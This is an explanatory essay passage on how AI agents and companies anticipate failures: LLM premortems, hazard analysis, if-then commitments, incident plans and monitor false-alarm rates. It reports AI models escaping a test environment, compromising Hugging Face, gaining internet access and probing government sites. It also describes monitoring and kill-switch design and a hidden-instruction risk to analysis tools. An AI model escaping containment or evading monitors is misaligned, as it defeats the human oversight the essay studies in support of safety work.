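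Despite the name, the method differs from a human premortem because the model isn't told that the answer has already caused a disaster. Instead, the model considers harms that *might* follow, as the comparison group did in the 1989 experiment on prospective hindsight.

### Better plans

In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an agent check its plan before acting on it. To find out what to check for, they ran an agent three times on each practice task and kept the tasks with both successful and failed runs. A language model compared the runs, and the researchers reduced its findings to three common planning errors: not checking an answer against every condition in the question, choosing a poor tool, and reading sources too superficially. In one practice task, the agent named the actor Richard Griffiths in a failed run without checking all the conditions, while in a successful run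 it checked them and named Michael Gambon.

On GAIA, a test of practical tasks such as web research, the agent solved 58.2% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 59.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than the other methods did with the same tools. The agent also made a new plan whenever it got stuck, so anticipating failures may not account for the whole gain.

PreFlect has the agent check its plan for three errors drawn from earlier failures, rather than simply imagine what could go wrong. PreFlect warns that unguided criticism may add risks, such as made-up problems. The method is therefore more like a checklist than a premortem, since the agent works from past errors and doesn't assume that its present plan has failed.

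In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) counted failures directly by running models' plans in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. An immediate failure blocks a step, as when the cook tries to pick up an egg with full hands. A latent failure lets the plan run to the end, as when the cook slices raw chicken and then cuts salad on the same board. The coding agent could cause a latent failure by renaming a database while the nightly backup still uses the old name.

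Six models each planned 100 recipes, and even the best of them produced only 17 plans without an error. Lu and colleagues then tried a prompt they call counterfactual foresight. Before each step, the model checks what the cook is holding, whether the step is possible, what it will change and whether it creates a hazard. If a check fails, the model revises the step. They also tried a simpler method in which the model drafts the whole plan and then reviews it against a list of common errors. For the two models that gained most, the average numbers of failures per plan were:

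| Method | GPT-5.4, immediate | GPT-5.4, latent | Claude Opus 4.6, immediate | Claude Opus 4.6, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 2.64 | 1.06 |
| Draft, then review | 1.22 | 0.40 | 1.90 | 0.26 |
| Step-by-step foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Foresight cut immediate failures by 73% for GPT-5.4 and 80% for Claude, and latent failures by 69% and 72%. But 46% of GPT-5.4's plans and 48% of Claude's still contained a failure. Latent failures fell by only 16 to 26% in the other four models.

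Lu and colleagues' conclusion that foresight is much better than reviewing a finished draft holds only for immediate failures. The two methods did about equally well on latent failures, which are the greater worry for a customer's database.

The foresight figures also overstate what a model can foresee unaided. The prompt mentions unwashed hands, shared cutting boards and uncooked eggs, which are among the hazards the simulator scores. Both models in the table also had more room to reason than with the ordinary prompt. Lu and colleagues' breakdown for GPT-5.4 suggests that naming the hazards mattered most. Tracking objects without the hazard checks left latent failures at 1.13 per plan, while the hazard checks alone halved them to 0.55. Kitchen hazards are well known, but a team releasing a new kind of agent can't write a prompt that names hazards nobody has thought of.

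An agent still needs foresight even if it can learn as it goes. When GPT-5.4 saw the result of every step, immediate failures almost disappeared (0.06 per plan), but latent failures rose to 1.98 per plan. Latent failures come from steps that appear to work, so an agent that relies on error messages gets no warning of them.

Step-by-step foresight is closer to hazard analysis than to a premortem, since the model works forward through the plan.

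In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to warn an agent, using the agent's own successful and failed runs of the same tasks. The second model interrupts only when it predicts that the agent's next action will cause problems. With these warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 54.6% to 78.9% on simulated science tasks and from 72.7% to 80.4% on website tasks.

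In a pilot study for the same project, warnings of failure made up 77% of the predictions that led the agent to change its action, but only 29% of those that didn't. On the science tasks, giving the agent only the warnings worked nearly as well as giving it every prediction. On the website tasks, it barely helped (72.9%, against 72.7% with no help), so the later training must have made the difference there. The coding-agent team could copy this approach after some months of use, but it has no failed runs to train on before the first release.

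### Premortem prompts and forecasts

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gave models the harder task of saying in advance what their own conclusions would depend on. The paper defines a crux as a question on which a model's separate attempts at a problem disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. In one example, a coding agent skips every input that crashes its program, without mentioning its assumption that those inputs don't matter. Whether they matter is a crux for anyone deciding whether to accept the agent's work.

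The researchers had models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, about 30 times each. Without seeing any of the forecasts, a model listed the likely cruxes, the questions on which forecasts would disagree. Separately, the researchers compared finished forecasts in pairs and extracted the questions on which each pair actually disagreed. They took 25 questions from each list, grouped those with the same meaning, and counted the groups that contained questions from both lists.

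Some groups would be mixed by chance, so they also shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from. With 25 questions in each list, a group of two has a 51% chance of being mixed after a shuffle, and a group of three has a 77% chance. A question alone in its group can't match any other question.

For basketball, 13.4% of the groups were mixed, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. For Metaculus, 39.9% were mixed, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. These gaps mean that the two lists tended to be about different things. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model asked whether free throws would be decisive, while one of the real disagreements was over how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. The gaps don't mean that random guesses would have predicted the cruxes better, because the shuffle only relabels questions that the models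 had already produced.

The Metaculus comparison was somewhat unfair because the forecasts drew on web searches that the predicting model never saw. For basketball, though, the model had read every report behind the forecasts. Vague wording doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers asked for more specific questions, the gap shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points, but only because the shuffled figure fell while the real overlap stayed at about 17%.

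One of the 11 Metaculus prompts was a premortem, in which the model had to imagine that the consensus forecast had turned out badly wrong, first too high and then too low, and identify what everyone had missed. Reber and colleagues didn't use this prompt for basketball, and they pooled the answers to all 11 Metaculus prompts without reporting a separate result for it. Their finding therefore counts against asking models for cruxes in general, but not against premortems in particular. They have published the models' outputs, so somebody could score the premortem separately.

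The basketball predictions came from a very small model, GPT-5.4 nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 made the Metaculus ones. A crux is also not the same as a failure mode, and the scoring gives a trivial crux as much weight as a vital one. Reber and colleagues describe another test, CruxBench, that does weigh importance. Eight models each named one question per prediction market, and the score depended on how far the market moved around the time the answer became known. The best model scored 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random and 0.129 for picking the best moment in hindsight.

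There is a separate result for a premortem prompt in Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues' *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). They tested 37 additions to a plain forecasting prompt on four models and 100 questions, and measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

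The premortem improved the score by 0.008, which was far from significant after a correction for testing many prompts (p = .774). In a simpler analysis, the improvement was 0.013, which was also not significant after the correction (p = .089). Combining the premortem with another prompt about imagined scenarios worsened the score by 0.004, also not a significant change. The models tested were from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

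Forecasting is also an odd use for a premortem. A combined prompt from the same study has the model explain why the event definitely happened and then why it definitely didn't, whereas a team holding a premortem explains only the failure. Still, of the teams discussed here, only Schoenegger's and Reber's had models treat a bad outcome as a fact, and neither has shown that it helps.

Reber and colleagues suggest comparing several attempts as a practical alternative to asking for cruxes in advance. For one basketball game, the comparisons cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents, excluding the forecasts themselves, while asking cost about 1 cent. The release lead could have the coding agent plan the same data move nine times. If five plans pause the nightly backup and four don't, the team has found a question to settle before the move. Reber and colleagues have tried this only with forecasts, and they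 leave open whether it works for plans and code changes.

### Hazard lists for developers

Tools such as Farsight use a model to suggest harms. Other researchers have had models carry out a formal hazard analysis, which gives the model a procedure to follow. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to systems built on machine learning and reports that models were effective at working through the method's checklist of questions for each command. This could help with the omissions that hospital teams overlooked, because tedium doesn't cause software to skip rows.

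In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), people rated a model's output on an example from the STPA handbook. Of 50 unsafe control actions, they judged 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. Of 50 loss scenarios, which describe how harm could come about, they judged 49 correct and useful.

About one in five of the unsafe control actions was not useful, which an engineer could easily tolerate. But the raters seem to have been generous about the scenarios. The listed control actions concern an aircraft's automatic brakes, yet the first five scenarios include a wing breaking and an autopilot failing in mid-flight. Only one scenario in the whole set was rated not useful, so the raters must have counted at least one of these two as useful. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen the example in training. And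 the percentages cover only what the model listed, so they don't measure how many hazards it missed.

To find the hazards a model misses, researchers need a list of known ones. *SAFARI* (2026) compares models' answers with experts' hazard analyses from the car industry. In one case, a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour is 33 metres behind a slower one. Both the experts and the model described the car hitting the vehicle ahead, but the experts had it suddenly drive forward on a downhill road, while the model had it accelerate on a straight road. The model's answer identified the malfunction and the crash but left out the slope and the distance, which affect whether a driver could still prevent the crash. A lenient judge would count this as a match. For the coding agent, "the agent deletes live records" would similarly leave out that the deletion happens during a backup, when there is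 no good copy to restore.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) found a more serious gap in five models that read sensor data in 60 scenarios. When a single sensor exceeded its limit, the models were almost always right. When several sensors were high at once but each was still below its own limit, all five scored near zero on giving a precautionary warning. This is a small study by one researcher, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are well behind today's best. But many accidents begin with several readings that are each acceptable, and the coding agent's double-charging problem similarly arises from three facts that are harmless on their own.

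Comparisons with human experts are encouraging for a narrower task. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) compared two models with seven experts in preliminary security risk analysis, counting how many samples each classified wrongly. The experts were more accurate than the general-purpose model, but the model with specialised training beat six of the seven experts and took 18 seconds. Classifying a supplied case is easier than noticing that a case is missing, so the result is better evidence that models can sort a list of risks than that they can write one.

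Models are less dependable when they rank the failure modes they find. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, concludes that models speed up the writing of an FMEA and suggest new failure modes, but score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection inconsistently. Because an FMEA multiplies these scores together, even slight inconsistencies can move an item far up or down the list.

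A model that analyses hazards can also be vulnerable to them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports the results of running its STPA tool on itself. One danger the tool identified was that instructions hidden in a system description could make it play down or omit hazards. If the coding-agent team pastes customers' records into such a tool to ask what could go wrong, a hidden instruction that could mislead the agent might also mislead the tool.

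### Why running it again may not help

Running a model many times is cheap, so it is tempting to treat fifty runs as fifty experts. But the runs share the same training and usually the same prompt and documents. If one run has probability p of listing a hazard, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Repeated runs can catch hazards that a single run misses by chance, but they help very little with hazards the model almost never lists. If a model lists a hazard in one run out of five, on average, there is an 11% chance that ten runs will all miss it. If it lists the hazard in one run out of a thousand, the chance that all runs miss it is 99% for ten runs and 37% for a thousand.

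A capture-recapture estimate from two runs won't reveal the problem, because both will tend to list the same things.

The crux experiments show this kind of repetition. In basketball, two random halves of the questions a model had named in advance overlapped with each other 4.4 times as much as the named questions overlapped with the real disagreements. The model consistently expected the same things to matter, and many of them were irrelevant to those disagreements. This happened even though the researchers had varied the prompts, including one that asked for at least 12 factors and another that argued against the favourite. On Metaculus, 55 calls per event produced between 243 and 359 different questions, but only 25 of them entered each comparison. The full list may have included a crux that the 25 missed, but a developer reading 300 questions might overlook it too.

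Using a different company's model may help less than one would hope. The five models Iqbal tested came from five developers, and all had the same weakness. Reber and colleagues tried 27 combinations of models and matching rules, and in all 27 the predicted questions overlapped with the real ones less than the shuffle did. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, which may be why they overlook similar things.

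Giving a model different information in each run is a more promising way to get varied answers than rewording the prompt. The release lead could give one run the agent's code, another the customers' complaints and a third the backup schedule, then ask the engineers to add what none of those documents contain. For example, a model can't take into account that the night engineer has no authority to switch the agent off if nobody has written that down.

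## Advance commitments and incident plans at AI companies

A list of failure modes protects people only if someone is ready to act when one occurs. The coding-agent team has to decide in advance who may switch the agent off, and on what evidence. Since late 2023, AI companies have published if-then commitments for much larger dangers, promising in advance to take a stated action if a stated condition arises. Very little of the evidence from the hundreds of experiments on Gollwitzer's if-then plans applies to these commitments, even though they sound like a bigger version of the same thing.

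### From one person's plan to a company's promise

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay release or further development if they aren't ready. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. His main example is the ability to guide a malicious person through producing a chemical or biological weapon. To define this more precisely, he imagines somebody with perhaps $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise, and suggests that a "substantial chance" of success might mean more than 10%.

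An individual's if-then plan needs no such definitions. When the release lead sees the approval window open, she takes her hand off the mouse. She relies on her own attention and memory and needs nobody's permission. To carry out a company's commitment, people have to measure whether the condition holds, agree on the result, and persuade someone with authority to order a step that may cost a great deal of money.

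The measurement alone is hard. The ideal test of Karnofsky's tripwire would be to give novices the model and see whether they could make the weapon more often than a control group, but nobody can do this responsibly. Researchers can instead use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to learn where advice helps most. Most often they ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these probably lacks the capability, but one that does well may still lack it. Testers can also fail to bring out a model's full ability, or give it problems whose answers it saw in training. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the company acts when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

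Incentives are the other large difference. No one is penalized when the release lead reads a command aloud, but a company that stops training loses time to its competitors, and its own employees usually decide whether the condition for stopping has been met. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wants outside audits and, eventually, regulation. He also describes "escape clauses", which let a company drop its promise if a rival that has made no such promise is about to build a more capable model.

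The psychological experiments are relevant to only one part of the process, in which the engineer on duty has to notice an alarm and respond correctly. Even there, large field trials have mostly found small effects, and a well-rehearsed plan can lead to the wrong response when a different problem sets off the same alarm. Experiments on students pressing keys can't show whether a company will keep its promise, because that depends on measurement, authority and money.

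Like if-then plans, if-then commitments require somebody to think of the danger first. Karnofsky acknowledges that risks nobody has thought of may matter more than those today's tripwires cover, but he argues that many dangers call for the same precautions. Strong security for a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, helps no matter what a thief wants them for. Tested backups similarly protect the coding agent's customers whether records are lost because of a confusing database name or a hidden instruction.

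Karnofsky also thinks the commitments suit a few discrete catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents. The lead's approvals of unread commands are an example of the latter, because no single command is alarming enough to serve as a tripwire.

The best argument for making the promises anyway is that people can agree on them without agreeing about the future. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year will want the safeguards soon, and someone who never expects it will think the promise requires little beyond some testing. The promise also gives engineers a date to work towards. These planning and coordination benefits don't depend on anyone's memory.

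### Checklists in simulated emergencies

Surgery provides the closest trial evidence on whether responses written in advance help in an emergency. Cardiac arrest or massive bleeding during an operation is common in a large hospital but rare for any one clinician, much as a serious incident is rare for any one engineer. Arriaga and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, tested teams from three institutions on such crises in a simulated operating room. There were 17 teams and 106 scenarios, according to HealthDay's *Checklists Up Performance in Operating-Room Crises*. Each team managed half of its scenarios, chosen at random, with a set of crisis checklists and the rest from memory.

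The teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them. AHRQ (2013), the US health agency that funded the trial, says the checklists made teams nearly 75% less likely to miss a critical step. Every team worked both with and without the checklists, so a few outstanding teams could not have produced the gap.

This effect is much larger than those found in large trials of planning exercises. It is evidence about responding to emergencies, which is what incident plans are for, but not about anticipating them, because doctors already knew about each crisis and how to treat it. The researchers also scored teams on whether they followed the treatment steps in a simulation, not on whether real patients lived.

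The checklists also work differently from an if-then plan, because someone reads the response aloud instead of having to recall it when the cue appears. An AI company that wants to apply the surgical result should therefore put a short written playbook within reach of the engineer on duty, instead of asking her to memorise one. She still has to recognise the emergency and open the right page.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable randomised trial of incident playbooks or drills in software or security. A company could run one cheaply. If engineers missed steps at the same rates as the surgical teams, and each step were independent of the others, about 64 steps in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten important steps per drill, that is seven drills with a playbook and seven without. Steps in the same drill tend to go wrong together, so doubling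 the number of drills would be safer. The playbook and the drills should cover failures from the team's own list, such as the agent deleting live records during a backup.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promises not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and theft.

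On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes this as a proactive decision. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed.

The decision looks less optional under a rule described on the same page, which requires Anthropic to apply the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 seems to have met the second condition. Whether or not the rule required the decision, Anthropic had written down the trigger and the response in advance, and it acted before it was certain that the model had reached the threshold, which is the purpose of Karnofsky's buffer.

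Anthropic could act quickly because its staff had started early. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they began preparing when the latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need the protections. These came to more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the model's weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights fill a terabyte and the limit is 10 megabytes a second, copying them out takes about 28 hours, which gives the security team time to notice.

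Anthropic also wrote an exit condition that let it remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Many commitments lack one, which gives people who fear that a precaution will become permanent a reason to resist starting it.

The weak point of an advance commitment is that the company controls its wording. The promise is looser if the company may rewrite a standard the week before it applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) took effect on 31 March, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) replaced it on 14 May, eight days before the release of Opus 4. Both open with the same summary of the promise, so someone who read only the summary would not know what had changed. A policy from 2023 does need updating, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for revising the policy,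 along with conditions for halting development, among the elements that companies' safety policies share.

Researchers solved a similar problem with preregistration. An outsider judging whether a company kept its word should compare its conduct with the version of its commitments in force before anyone could foresee the trigger. For Opus 4, that would be a version from before spring 2025. Anthropic kept its central promise to have stronger safeguards running when it could no longer rule out the danger. It also listed stronger protection against sophisticated insiders as work still to do.

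### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI also had a written rule. Under the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which Karnofsky quotes, the company could continue developing a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, which excluded the top level, "critical". The April 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, top management can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

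The rule came into play on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. Roughly, a model at that level can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing at this threshold.

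Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and error) for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The threshold probably explains some of what OpenAI did in August, and an incident in July probably explains some of the rest. If the two weeks were over when OpenAI wrote about them on 18 August, they began by 4 August, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to this incident, but in its own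 post OpenAI listed the incident first of the two developments that had added urgency.

OpenAI had also specified the response much less completely than the trigger. It writes that it defined its stronger security requirements over the weeks after the July incident, and that many workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to environments that met the new standard. Anthropic had built its safeguards before it needed them, whereas OpenAI broadly kept its promise to have sufficient safeguards but had to work out what they were while training was stopped.

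The July incident is also a case of imperfect foresight. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on their main training runs, because it considered those the riskiest work, but the incident happened during an evaluation of cyber skills. Ranking risks is sensible when monitoring takes a lot of computing (OpenAI estimates about 20% of the computing used by the work it monitors), but the ranking is a prediction about where failures will occur, and a team can get it wrong.

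### The 30-minute rule and the September pause

A second commitment in OpenAI's August post is much closer to an if-then plan. When monitoring identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

This is a good rule because it has a trigger, a deadline and a default that favours caution, so a team that can't decide has to stop. However, the post gives the job to three teams and doesn't name anyone who must give the order.

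The rule was tested within five weeks, when a research model gained limited internet access during training on 20 September. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) gives the timings from OpenAI's report. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied, as it seems to have, OpenAI stopped the job about two hours late. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed.

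So the plan worked for detection but failed for response. A premortem might have raised this possibility, since it is not hard to imagine pressing the button and having nothing happen. A drill would have been more likely to find the problem. The coding-agent team likewise can't tell from a document whether its off switch works.

OpenAI then went further than its published rule, which called for pausing the activity that had caused the alarm. The company stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models until 1 October. It seems to have decided on this wider pause at the time rather than in advance. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. The company promised to resume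 "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, and expected to pause again in future.

A company's confidence is a poor condition for ending a training pause, because nobody outside can check it and it tends to grow with the cost of waiting. On 28 September, with training still stopped, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. Training resumed three days later. On 22 October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI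 resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The findings show why someone other than the company should help decide when a pause can end, although they don't show that OpenAI resumed too early, because it may have had other protections in place.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, turns much of this experience into standing procedure. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the company now trains its most capable models without an internet connection and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. If the control system fails, the models stop too.

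The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. If monitoring takes 15 minutes to detect a problem and people use all of their 30 minutes to think, a model stays active for about 46 minutes. OpenAI has removed the thinking time for one trigger. Software stops the job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Unlike a person's if-then plan, a coded rule doesn't fade by the third month, but it will act on a false alarm unless somebody has planned for one.

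### Who decides that a promise is due

In all these cases, the company that made the promise also ran the tests, interpreted the results and chose when to resume. Independent experts raised this issue when OpenAI withheld a new model in September because it had not met the company's safety standard. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make them. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell cars with brakes that sometimes fail.

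Baronchelli also pointed out that tests of a single agent can't always predict what a group of agents will do. Even a clear if-then commitment could therefore miss a failure that appears only when many models work together, if its trigger depends on testing one model at a time.

Companies also differ about what should trigger a pause. After OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Even if that is true, a company that believes its safeguards make a pause unnecessary still needs to state what evidence would change its mind.

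The LessWrong essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that AI companies act as though they had promised in 2020 to pause development if a model ever showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, and the essay criticises companies for carrying on.

Hindsight weakens the argument, because somebody who writes triggers in 2026 for the people of 2020 already knows which ones would have gone off and can leave out those that would now look silly. Real forecasters might have written a trigger for a machine that passes as human in conversation, and few people would now wish they had stopped there. The essay is right, though, that people get used to warning signs. A team that sees the coding agent ignore an instruction once a month will soon regard this as normal, unless it committed in writing beforehand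 to treat it as a warning.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn some of these promises into duties. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its requirements for finding risks are the most demanding of any of the main rules. Signatories with the most capable models must identify systemic risks through a structured process and develop scenarios for them. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

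California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

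In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in response to the first two sets of rules. It covers OpenAI's legal duties, while the existing Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the legal one depends on how much computing power went into a model. A problem that an engineer spots may therefore trigger one document but not the other.

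None of these laws requires companies to run a premortem or measure how many incidents they had foreseen. An agent wiping one customer's database would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California or New York, so the coding-agent team can't rely on the law to determine what to record.

Incident reports could still help researchers check teams' predictions, and companies are also compiling them for their own purposes. In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and began a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Under its current policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company also searches for cases. If it also kept the risk lists that its teams wrote before each project, someone could count how many of the incidents were on those lists.

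### Rewriting one promise for the coding agent

Suppose the coding-agent team has told customers, "We take data loss seriously and will pause the agent if significant problems arise." Nobody could ever show that the company had broken this promise. It doesn't define a significant problem, name anyone who must act, or set a time by which they must do so. The team could replace it with the following:

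| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent deletes or changes live customer records without a recorded approval, or tries to. |
| Owner | The engineer on duty, who needs nobody's permission. If she doesn't answer within two minutes, the release lead takes over. |
| Response | Cut the agent's write access to every customer database, save its logs and phone the release lead. If a data move is under way, hold it where it is and do not restart the agent. |
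| Deadline | Five minutes after the alert. If nobody has acted by then, software cuts the access. |
| Exit condition | The team has found the cause, reproduced the failure on a test database, shown that the fix prevents it and restored any lost records. An engineer from another team has checked all this and signed. |

The trigger includes failed attempts because they warn the team without harming a customer. Software can check whether the trigger has been met, so nobody has to argue about it. Naming an owner with the authority to act addresses a problem the team listed in its premortem.

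Cutting write access is milder than shutting the agent down. It stops further damage, and the team can reverse it in seconds. People will follow a rule more readily if acting on it unnecessarily does little harm.

The exit condition took the most thought, because the pressure to restart will come from people with good reasons, such as customers waiting for their data. Meeting it requires evidence that another engineer can inspect. The team might add a 30-day delay before any proposed change to the promise takes effect, so that nobody can loosen the wording during an incident.

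The team should then test the plan. On a normal workday, someone could have the agent attempt an unapproved deletion on a test database and time the response. The first test will probably reveal a mundane problem, such as a phone number that belongs to a former employee.

### The price of false alarms

A clear trigger will sometimes go off when nothing is wrong. When real events are rare, this happens far more often than most people expect.

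Suppose that the agent carries out 1,000 runs, each of them one task for one customer, and that two involve a real unapproved change. The monitor detects 95% of real events and gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless runs:

- Real alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- False alarms: 998 × 0.01 = 9.98
- Share of alarms that are real: 1.9 / (1.9 + 9.98) = 0.16

Only about 16% of the alarms are real, even though the monitor is right about 99% of the time. If the agent carries out 1,000 runs a day, the engineers will get about 12 alarms, ten of them false. Within a few weeks, they may clear alarms as carelessly as the release lead approves commands late in the day.

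A more sensitive monitor would hardly help. Even if it detected every real event, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of harmless runs would raise that share to 66%.

One way to do this is to check each alarm again. If a second monitor confirms 90% of real events and only 10% of false alarms, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, about 63% of the remaining alarms are real. However, the two together miss 14.5% of real events, compared with 5% for the first alone. OpenAI's monitoring also works in stages. Detectors that use little compute run all the time and pass what they flag to automated investigators that use more.

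Whether to stop before investigating depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, an immediate stop is worthwhile when

p × (harm that the stop prevents) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless stop)

With *p* at 0.16, stopping at once is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than about 5.25 times the cost of a needless stop. If a needless stop costs $400 in delays, that threshold is about $2,100. Losing a customer database would easily cost more than that, so the team should cut write access first and investigate afterwards. If the alarm is about slow responses, the team should investigate before stopping anything.

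A larger share of alarms are false for the worst failures because these are also the rarest. If only two runs in 10,000 involve a real event, the same monitor produces about 102 alarms, and fewer than 2% of them are real. A company that promises to stop whenever the monitor reports such an event would stop for about fifty false alarms for every real event, and it should work out whether it can accept that before it publishes the promise.
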